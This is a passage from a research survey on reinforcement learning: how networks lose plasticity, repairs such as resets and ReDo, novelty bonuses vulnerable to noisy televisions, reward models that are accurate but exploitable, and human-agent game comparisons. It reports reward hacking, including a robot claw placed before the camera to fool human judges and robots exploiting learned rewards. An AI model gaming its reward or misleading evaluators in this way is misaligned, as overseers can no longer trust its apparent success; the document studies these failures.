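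Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on recorded Atari play. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank fell until only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions were active, and scores generally fell with it. This happened even with four times as much recorded play. In a small grid world, the rank collapsed even when they restarted the network from random weights before every round of targets. It did not collapse when they replaced the network's own estimates with the returns that followed in the recorded play, so they concluded that bootstrapping was central to the problem.

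Sokar and colleagues instead emphasise that the targets change. They trained a network to classify images without bootstrapping, and the number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time the labels were shuffled. In DQN, the number rose even when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, so changing data was not the main cause. DQN uses bootstrapping and also has changing targets. It seems that bootstrapping can reduce the rank of even a fresh network, and that changing targets can make neurons dormant without bootstrapping.

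Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 30 sets of random targets, one after another, for the same 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Small networks became worse at fitting each new set, while networks with about a million parameters improved. The researchers then took copies of DQN and two later agents at different stages of Atari training. In most games, copies from later in training were modestly worse at fitting new targets. Feature rank fell consistently only in games where reward was rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

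In games where Rainbow, one of the later agents, scored below the human reference, networks with low feature rank scored less than half the reference, and those with high rank tended to do better. In a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one agent's features collapsed, and it learned nothing until they recovered.

Networks can also collapse when rewards are frequent. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied PPO, which has one network for the policy and usually a second to estimate returns. The policy network's rank declined in five of six Atari games, and the score collapsed in three, including Phoenix, a shooting game with frequent rewards. Training longer on each batch of experience made the collapse happen sooner. By the end, nearly every unit in the last hidden layer was inactive, and the policy chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities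 on every screen.

PPO has a safeguard meant to stop any single update from changing the policy too much. Moalla and colleagues explain that it fails here because it checks each screen separately. When all the screens share one remaining feature, an update for one screen also changes the action probabilities on the others.

To test the effect of rare rewards, researchers hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix at random. Letting the two networks share their early layers had helped the agent in ordinary Phoenix but made it worse in this version. The game was otherwise the same, so the missing rewards caused the difference.

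### Resets and other repairs

An agent can also damage its network by training too much on its first experiences. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent collect 100 observations of a simulated four-legged robot, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those observations alone. The agent did not recover, even after training on almost a million new observations. No one would train an agent this way in practice, but an agent also performed poorly with nine updates per step instead of the usual one.

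One remedy is to *reset* the network periodically, giving its last few layers new random weights while keeping the stored experience. The score drops at first but usually recovers quickly, because the agent can relearn from that experience. On 26 Atari games, resets raised the average human-normalised score from 38% to 48%, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results. Two agents that control simulated robots improved by about a third. Resets did not help on some tasks, such as one where the ordinary agent already succeeded consistently.

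Sokar and colleagues make a smaller change, called ReDo. It gives dormant neurons new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which hardly disturbs the network's output. On 17 Atari games with four times DQN's usual number of updates, ReDo did better than resets. Reinitializing random neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse, so the benefit depended on choosing dormant neurons. Making the network two or four times as wide helped only slightly and left about the same percentage of neurons dormant.

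Other methods try to prevent the loss. Lyle and colleagues add ten extra outputs to the network and penalise it by

Σᵢ [gᵢ(x; θ) − 100 gᵢ(x; θ₀)]²

where gᵢ is an extra output, θ is the network's current parameters and θ₀ its parameters before training. The untrained network gives different outputs for different screens, so the trained one has to keep features that distinguish them. This method, InFeR, improved Rainbow's results over 57 Atari games as a whole, mostly in games where Rainbow had been far below the human reference. It slowed learning in a few others, including Asteroids, and a wider network reduced that cost.

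Moalla and colleagues penalise changes in the features between one version of the policy and the next. With this penalty, PPO no longer collapsed in Phoenix or in one of the other two affected games.

These repairs do not reliably work together or carry over to other settings. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that ReDo became less effective in newer kinds of network. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to three robot-control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the noise in the agent's observations increased. But resets combined with layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's outputs on a common scale, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

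### Exploration or representation

Researchers usually explain a score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge by the agent's failure to reach the distant first reward, not by lost features. Exploration bonuses do help, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent with such a bonus began to score within 20 million steps.

Lyle and colleagues argue that poor exploration does not fully explain why agents fail at Montezuma's Revenge. They trained Double DQN, the version of DQN that corrects its overestimates, on the game. It explored only by occasionally pressing a random button, and its score stayed at zero throughout. When they added InFeR and kept the same exploration rule, the agent scored, and in the last 40 million frames of training it overtook Rainbow, which explores in a more sophisticated way.

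The result doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations, because InFeR could have improved the agent's exploration even though the exploration rule was the same. A network with collapsed features gives nearly the same estimates on every screen, so the agent will tend to press the same button over and over, apart from the random presses. If the network still distinguishes screens, the agent will choose different actions in different places and may wander further.

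Resets have a similar problem, because they suddenly change what the agent does. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, designed a test to avoid it. They froze the last layers of a trained network, h, and added two identical copies of a new, random set of layers, so that the output became

h(x) + n₁(x) − n₂(x)

Only n₁ continues to learn. The two new parts cancel at first, so the agent behaves exactly as before, and the number of trainable parameters stays the same. If the agent then scores higher than an untouched copy, the likely reason is that the old layers had become hard to train.

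In Phoenix, where the ordinary agent had stopped improving, this *plasticity injection* doubled the final score. The agent had also stopped improving in Assault, another shooting game, but injection made no difference there. From around 2,800 points, Assault requires an action that was useless earlier, and the agent had not discovered it. The scores had therefore levelled off because of lost plasticity in Phoenix and poor exploration in Assault.

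Checking whether an agent has already had the experience it needs is another way to separate the explanations. In the primacy-bias experiments, two agents had that experience but failed to learn from it. One was a four-legged robot. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a fresh agent, the fresh agent learned quickly. The other had to swing a pole upright and received reward only when it succeeded. It was not improving, although it had reached the goal in roughly 2% of its attempts. With resets, it learned a nearly perfect policy.

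*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied plasticity injection in two robot-control tasks, either to the network that chooses actions or to the one that estimates returns. It concluded that loss of plasticity in the network that estimates returns was the main obstacle to efficient learning.

None of the experiments above gives evidence this direct for Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that keeps failing to reach the first reward clearly has an exploration problem, however good its features are. But it may also be losing features, which would make it slow to learn from that reward once it found it. Exploration can also affect how much plasticity a network loses, so poor exploration and lost features are not strict alternatives as explanations. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found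 that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions had a significant effect on how much plasticity it lost.

### Whether feature loss causes low scores

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) present the strongest evidence against a simple causal link in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. They trained agents on recorded play, as Kumar and colleagues had, but tried a much wider range of settings. Effective rank correlated with score within a narrow range of settings, but not over the full range, where some networks scored very well despite collapsed ranks and others scored poorly with high ranks.

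The relation between rank and score depended heavily on the type of unit. Among networks with ReLUs, those above the lowest quarter for rank scored 1.65 higher than the rest on a normalised scale in Gravitar, where reward is rare, but only 0.08 higher in Asterix, where it is frequent. Among networks with tanh units, which do not get stuck at zero output as ReLUs can, the difference in Gravitar was 0.03 and could easily have been chance. All of these agents learned from recordings, so differences in exploration cannot explain the 1.65 gap in Gravitar. Differences in learning rate and other settings might explain it, because the researchers could not set the rank directly.

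A low rank is sometimes harmless. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the rank often collapsed within the first few updates, while the agent was learning simple behaviour, and then rose again with no harm to the score. The collapse that hurt the score came late in training, when many ReLUs had stopped activating.

Attempts to raise the rank have also had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest singular values. When the agent learned from recorded play, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. When the agent gathered its own experience, the penalty raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues concede that the penalty treats a symptom and not the root cause. Lyle and colleagues gave Rainbow's last layer extra features from a random, untrained network, which did not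 help. More features are evidently not enough if the rest of the network cannot learn.

Dormant neurons are an imperfect indicator too. Sokar and colleagues removed them during training and the score did not change, so their inactivity does no harm beyond the loss of what they might have learned later. A more recent paper, *Measure gradients, not activations!*, argues that low activity is a poor guide in networks with other types of unit and with normalisation, and proposes measuring the corrections that reach each neuron during training. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that, when several agents learn together, repair methods work better if they select neurons by a different criterion. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which studies image classification networks, notes that dormancy mainly captures neurons with low activity.

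Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) calls the cause unclear, and Grieco and colleagues say much the same. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two mechanisms, a loss of rank and weaker corrections passed back through the network during training. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training, but that the main problem in the hardest noisy tasks was unstable learning from bootstrapped targets.

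Complete collapse surely causes low scores, since an agent whose features are the same on every screen cannot respond to the game. The experiments with fresh networks and plasticity injection are also good evidence that less visible damage can hold an agent back. A moderate fall in rank, or a rise in the number of dormant neurons, is much weaker evidence that lost features are holding an agent back. To find out whether they explain a particular low score, a researcher would need to repair the network, or train a fresh one on the same experience, and see whether the score improves.

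## Novelty bonuses and learned rewards that a poor representation makes exploitable

In most of the cases so far, either the reward or the representation was at fault, and a researcher could fix the faulty one without changing the other. The two causes combine when a program computes the reward from a network's features. Designers do this when a game gives points too rarely for an agent to learn from them, or when no one can write a formula for success. Any flaw in the features is then also a flaw in the reward, and training steers the agent towards it.

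### Rewarding prediction errors

Agent57 owed part of its success at Montezuma's Revenge to an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common way to compute such a reward is to train a network to predict what the agent will see next, and to reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. If φ(x) stands for the features of a screen x, and f(xₜ, aₜ) is the network's prediction of the next screen's features after action aₜ, the bonus is

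r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

or the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual features. The agent adds this bonus, multiplied by some weight, to the game's own reward. The network trains on everything the agent sees, so its error shrinks in familiar places and the agent has to go somewhere new to keep earning.

That reasoning fails if the error never shrinks. Suppose an agent can spend each step either in a room or in front of a screen, and a single feature describes what it sees. In the room the feature is always 1, and the network starts by predicting 0 and halves its error with each visit. The screen shows 0 or 1 at random, so even the best prediction, 0.5, is always wrong by 0.5.

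| Visit | Prediction in the room | Bonus in the room | Bonus at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.0156 | 0.25 |

The room's total bonus can never exceed about 1.33, while the screen's total passes that after six visits and keeps growing. Giving the bonus a smaller weight doesn't help an agent that hasn't found any of the game's own rewards, because it shrinks both bonuses by the same factor. A person would see static and walk away. Researchers call the agent's attraction to the screen the *noisy-TV problem*.

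The features determine whether the screen produces a bonus. If φ excluded the screen, the network would have nothing there to predict, and the bonus would be zero.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents using only this kind of bonus as reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent that only tries to stay alive will score well.

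Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well. Agents that used them outscored random play in about 70% of the Atari games, compared with about 75% for agents that used *inverse dynamics features*, which a network learns by predicting which action the agent took between two successive screens. A second count in the same paper gives 67% and 71%. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) had proposed inverse dynamics features as a way to predict only changes that the agent could cause or that could affect it.

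The agents scored points without seeing the score because game designers tend to put new sights where they want players to go. In Breakout, every broken brick makes the pattern less familiar, and losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the network already predicts well. In other games, a higher bonus did not bring a higher score. In Pong, the agents kept the ball in play for longer and longer while their scores levelled off. When the researchers had agents control both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the emulator began to cycle through colours and stopped responding.

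Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in these games, so they created it in a maze. An agent had to cross nine rooms to reach a goal, which gave the only reward. The agent never found the goal without the bonus, but typically learned to get there every time with the bonus. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training.

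### Random network distillation

A prediction can be wrong because the network has seen few similar examples, because the outcome is random, because the network lacks the information or capacity to do better, or because its training has gone badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that only the shortage of examples makes the error useful as a bonus. Their method, *random network distillation* or RND, gets rid of the randomness by changing what the network has to predict. A target network g has random weights that never change, and a second network ĝ trains to reproduce its output for each screen the agent reaches. The bonus is

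r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the error falls as the agent sees more screens like it.

With RND, an agent averaged 8,152 points at Montezuma's Revenge after almost two billion frames of training. The average human score was 4,753, and the same learning algorithm, PPO, scored 2,497 without a bonus. An otherwise similar agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next screen scored 400.

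That last agent kept crossing the boundary between two rooms, which acted as a noisy television inside the game. Because the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, no network could predict whether an agent close to the boundary would cross it on the next step, so the prediction error stayed high. Both rooms were very familiar by then, so RND would have given almost no bonus for either.

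Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or went in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but seldom finished the level, which requires saving two keys for the last doors instead of using them immediately for points.

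It is less clear how much of the 8,152 points came from the bonus itself. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and tuned each one on Montezuma's Revenge. An older bonus, based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar screens, matched the newer ones and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The benchmark tested RND without other techniques that had contributed to its original score, so it didn't test the full method, but the results suggest that the rest of the agent mattered a great deal.

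RND also copes with randomness only when the random outcomes look familiar. If a television shows a new pattern at every step, RND's prediction error stays high. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports this failure in a world that was half noisy, when RND received the pixels of the noisy cells. When RND received only the agent's state, the failure disappeared, but late in training the agent still spent almost half its time in the noisy half.

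### Bonuses designed to ignore noise

More recent methods try to reward only the errors that experience can reduce. One option is to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself. In the invented example, the agent would then receive 0.75 for its first visit to the room, about 0.19 for its second, and nothing for the screen. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but noise makes progress hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* found that an early version, which relied on single measurements of error, still rewarded the agent at noisy cells and could do worse than moving at random. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* therefore trains a second network to estimate the average error before the latest update, and rewards the agent for the difference between that estimate and the current error, both on a logarithmic scale.

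One of its tests uses a simulated car with an extra action that replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. With this method, the share of possible situations that the agent visited fell from 77% without the noise to 67% with it. With inverse dynamics features, the share fell from 91% to 13%. Those features should leave out whatever the agent can't affect, but here the agent's own action triggered the noise, which is probably why they didn't help.

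This method was robust, but four of the six rival methods explored more than it did when there was no noise. One of the four trains several prediction networks and rewards the agent when they disagree. *CIG* (2026) explains that this should work because all the networks would learn to predict 0.5 at the noisy screen, so the bonus would vanish even though every prediction was still wrong. In the car test, the disagreement method fell from 91% to 61%. With only five runs per method, its gap to the 67% could be due to chance.

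Another option is to penalise noise directly, but this could discourage an agent from walking past a noisy television to reach the next room. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) rewards the agent for uncertainty it can reduce and penalises it for noise, but waives the penalty where the noisy place soon leads to something the agent can learn.

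Even a novelty bonus that shrinks each time an observation repeats can favour noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen the observation before. Suppose a quiet room always gives the same observation, and a random display shows four different ones equally often. Over 400 steps, the agent receives a total bonus of about 39 in the room and about 74 at the display, because the display spreads the repeats over four counts. Over a long enough period, the agent gets more reward from watching the display, even though it learns nothing about the world by doing so.

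### Water and flowers in Pokémon Red

In the role-playing game Pokémon Red, a player may take tens of thousands of actions before winning a badge, the main sign of progress. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game, told Dharna and colleagues that his first reward function gave a bonus for new screens. His program stored shrunken screen images and compared each screen the agent saw with the closest stored ones. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new image.

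The bonus quickly got the agent out of the starting room, but the agent then stayed in one part of the first town, which had animated water, flowers and people walking about. Different combinations of these could count as new screens. If the water had eight frames of animation, the flowers had four and one passer-by had 50 possible positions, a single view would produce 1,600 different screens. Whidden then required a screen to differ more from earlier ones to earn a reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

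Rewarding the agent for finding new places was a reasonable idea, but it failed because the program represented places as pixels. Two frames of the same pond could differ by more than the threshold, so the program could count the pond as a new place. The agent's reward stayed high while its behaviour went wrong, which is also what happens when the reward itself is faulty, as in CoastRunners.

Coarser features would therefore have helped too. If the program had recorded only that flowers were present, not their exact shape and colour, every frame of their animation would have matched the last. But Dharna and colleagues warn that the problem may move to the new features. A program that recorded which people were on the screen and where they stood would ignore the waves, but three people wandering over 20 squares can stand in 6,840 arrangements, each of which could count as new. Coarser features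 and higher thresholds can also hide things that matter, such as a small new object in a familiar room.

### The claw in front of the camera

When no one can write a formula for success, designers can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour and train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict their judgements. In the method that OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is to assume that

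P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips. If A gets 1 and B gets 3, the model predicts that the person will choose B about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, and the agent then trains on the model's rewards. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip.

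Another robot had to grasp objects, but it learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges had the right goal and applied it sensibly, but their representation of the scene was a single camera view that left out depth, so a claw in front of an object looked much like a claw around it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines that helped the judges estimate depth.

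### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

A reward model can also go wrong even when every judgement it learns from is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks for which they already had a true reward. They used it to label the better attempt in each of 52,326 recorded pairs, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained a robot using the reward model.

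| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | What the robot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Fold its arm and spin |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Move the spoon towards and behind the head |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Turn the end of its arm in circles |

These robots scored higher on the learned reward than robots that had trained on the true reward and did the task properly. These robots had therefore optimised the reward they were given, and the error was in the reward model.

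In most recorded attempts at the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The reward should rise as |d| decreases, but the learned reward rose as d decreased. The two are the same in front of the mouth, but once the spoon passes it, d becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising. The test pairs didn't reveal the error because they came from the same kind of recording. During training, however, the robot reached situations that the recordings hardly covered. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller similarly exploited their model of the game Doom.

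A reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well an agent trained with it behaved. When Tien and colleagues added errors and biases to the labels, some 99.5% accurate models led to worse behaviour than 98.5% accurate models trained on less data.

Further experiments suggest that the features caused the problem. In the reaching task, the recordings contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward, and removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved the robot's behaviour. In the scratching task, giving the model a ready-made feature for "scratched" helped, while more data and larger networks did not.

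In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food on the spoon, and 4% of the time when it could not. A robot with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the policy did not need to see the food. An agent can therefore fail because of a gap in the reward model's representation, even when its own representation is good enough for the task.

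Tien and colleagues collected all their labels before training the robots, whereas OpenAI's method kept collecting new judgements as the behaviour changed. A person who saw the arm spinning would presumably have rejected it, so collecting labels during training might have raised these success rates. But new judgements help little when the judges can't see the fault, as happened with the claw under OpenAI's method.

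### Removing the wrong features

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a single misleading feature, colour. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube was always the same colour. In the picking task, an ordinary image-based reward model chose the better attempt 83% of the time, but only 17% of the time after the colours were swapped. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model had learned to reward colour rather than size.

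Their remedy attaches a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ, and the method splits the features φ of each attempt into a part that points in the same direction as ψ,

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and a remainder. Training makes φ∥ account for the choice, and in the more successful version of the method it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both attempts.

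With reasons, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 71% when the model trained on two tasks and 96% when it trained on four. Some of this gain came from the variety of tasks. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, and training an ordinary model on all four raised its accuracy from 17% to 53%. Software generated the choices and reasons, and people's reasons may be less reliable.

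Reward models for language models have similar trouble with the length and style of answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate such features from the ones that should determine the reward. But removing one misleading feature may not be enough, because the model's score can still depend on others. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues added a penalty for length while training a small language model on a reward model's scores. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed either problem.

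Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix to a learned reward from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. Testers can tell them apart if they also examine the answers the language model produces after training on the corrected reward, and measure features other than the one they set out to fix. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published fixes and found this evidence reported for none of them.

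## People and agents on the same games: telling real skill from the two failures

Some agents outscore people because they are better at the game, but reward hacking and poor representations both produce scores that overstate an agent's ability. A gap in scores can also come from something about the person. Experiments in which people and agents play the same games help to separate these explanations, especially when researchers alter one thing about a game and see whose score changes.

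### What people know before they start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made other versions, most of which changed only how the game looked. The layout, the reward and the shortest route were the same in every version. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each one. Players were told which keys to press but nothing about the goal.

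| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
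| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

When the objects lost their familiar look, people took more than twice as long. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Hiding which parts of the screen were objects hurt performance even more. With every cue hidden, people moved almost at random, and many gave up. The researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard that version was.

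The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller one. People finished that game in about 3,000 key presses, and in about 6,500 after the researchers redrew it to remove familiar cues. The agent, which had no prior knowledge of ladders or monsters, needed about 4 million for either version. In further versions, it did about as well when the researchers hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the places where a player could walk and climb. It took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the design of its network, which applies the same filters to every part of the screen and so builds in the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things. The agent's figures average only the runs that succeeded,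 so they don't show how often it failed.

Prior knowledge explains part of the unevenness between games, but not the whole gap between people and agents. Even when the small game looked unfamiliar, the agent needed hundreds of times more key presses than people did.

The same knowledge can make people score badly. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that pressed buttons at random earned almost four times as much reward. Pressing buttons at random takes no skill, so the agent's lead came entirely from people pursuing a goal that the score did not measure, much as people in CoastRunners tried to win the race.

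### Learning unfamiliar rules

A second comparison uses games in which neither people nor agents can rely on familiar-looking objects. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings of 32 people who learned small grid games in a brain scanner. Every object was a coloured square, and players had to work out what each colour did and how to win. Each person played six games of nine levels each, with 60 seconds per level.

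People solved 75% of the levels they encountered. A deep Q-network with the correction for overestimated returns solved 28%, although the researchers trained it separately on each level and tried 256 sets of training settings per game. EMPA, an agent that continually updates its estimate of the game's rules and uses a simulator built from that estimate to plan, solved 64%. Eight reasoning models (language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering) solved between 11% and 65%.

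EMPA's result shows how much learning speed depends on how an agent represents a game. It learned each level in roughly as many steps as people did, whereas the deep Q-network needed orders of magnitude more. But EMPA started with a catalogue of the kinds of rule such games can have, so it only had to find out which ones applied. People had a similar advantage. Coloured squares hide what an object is for, but they still stand out from the background, and squares of the same colour behave alike. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, people's performance suffered most when those two cues were removed.

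A player who has understood the rules should also need few steps to win a level again. The median was 32 steps for people, 34 for EMPA and 189 for the deep Q-network, so the deep Q-network had evidently not learned an efficient way to repeat its wins.

The percentages are not strictly comparable. People moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won. A reasoning model had to win twice in a row to reach the next level, so a model that got stuck early missed later levels it might have solved. The models also received the game as text, with general hints about how such games work. These differences could easily move a score by several points, so the 64% for EMPA and 65% for the best reasoning model should count as a tie.

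### Where agents lead

People are worse than trained agents at some tasks. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten simple games, each in two forms that differ only in how much the player can see. Five people played all of them. They tended to beat the trained networks at card games, match them at board games and lose to them at control tasks. In one control task, the player pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, people averaged 0.22 on the easiest setting and 0.12 on the hardest.

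Balancing a pole tests almost nothing but quick and accurate correction. The scoring rule is hard to exploit, since the only way to keep scoring is to keep the pole up. The agent seems to do better here simply because it reacts faster and more precisely than a person using a keyboard.

When all the information was on the screen, a network without memory outscored people over the whole set of games. When the games hid information, people drew level because the network's score fell more than theirs, as one would expect without memory. People still did worse when they had to remember. In a card-counting game, their score on the easiest setting fell from 0.78 to 0.35 once the past cards were out of sight. With only five players, some of the averages are very rough.

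*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared college students with language-model agents on 20 text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. On a scale set by reference scores, the top human result was 84.3 and the best agent's was 81.8. That agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's own *harness* (the software that passes a language model observations, memory and tools).

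That comparison favors people. The 84.3 combines the scores of the best player on each game, selected from 21 to 30 people after they had played, using those same scores. An agent's figure is instead an average over its runs. An agent whose three runs peaked at 40, 60 and 80 would get 60, while the best of three people with those peaks would get 80. The average participant scored 43.6, below all but one of the agents tested. So the study supports the claim that some people can still beat these agents at their best, but not that people in general do.

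People and agents also played differently. In games that repeated exactly, consecutive attempts by the top three people shared about 54% of their action sequences, compared with 66% for agents. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, these people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). People did better than agents in GemForge, where the player has to discover recipes for valuable gems. One agent saw a few combinations fail, concluded that higher-value gems were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it had.

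Agents led in RedEye, a rescue that requires many steps in the right order, and in Model Auditor, where the player must infer the formula behind a machine's outputs. Their lead in Model Auditor came partly from their tools, since they wrote programs to fit the formula and the students were not allowed to use code. Persistence also seems to matter. One of the two best human players tested the machine 40 times in the first attempt, 17 times in each of the next two, once in the fourth and never in the fifth.

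### Whether better agents play more like people

Two studies of Atari agents suggest that the best agents play most like people, though neither study is conclusive. One might expect the opposite if high scores usually came from exploits or odd cues.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared the screens that agents and people reached in three Atari games and in Minecraft. They shrank every screen to 8 by 8 squares with four levels of brightness, so that nearly identical screens counted as one, and calculated

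S = (screens that both reached) / (screens that either reached)

If an agent reached 80 different screens and a person 40, with 20 in common, S would be 20/100, or 0.2. Across 26 pairings of an agent with a game, S had a correlation of 0.67 with the agent's reward. Within single games, the correlation ranged from 0.37 in Seaquest, a submarine game, to 0.96 in Minecraft. Each game had only five or seven agents, so those figures could be due to chance.

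Seaquest shows how loosely reward and similarity to people can be linked. PPO earned about five times as much reward per step as random play, but was only half as similar to people. PPO with a curiosity bonus earned more than twice PPO's reward and was the most human-like of the seven agents.

This is partly because of the measure, which includes every screen an agent reached during training. Agents that explore widely therefore score higher, including those that play at random. When Matusch and colleagues used a measure that also accounts for how often each screen appears, the correlation with reward fell from 0.67 to 0.26.

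Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, looked at which parts of the screen mattered. They took eye-tracking data from expert players, who had played at a slowed pace that gave them time to look properly, and trained a network to predict where an expert would look on any screen. For the agents, they blurred a small region around each point (i, j) and measured how much this changed the network's last internal layer:

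S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I blurred at i, j)‖²

where π(I) stands for that layer's output on screen I. A large value means that the region affects what the agent does. The correlation between the agent's map and the human one averaged 0.17 for untrained PPO networks and 0.32 after training, and it rose as the scores rose. Across other algorithms, from DQN to two evolutionary methods, agents with better scores also had more human-like maps. The correlation averaged 0.63 over five games. Guo and colleagues left out Montezuma's Revenge, where most of the algorithms scored zero.

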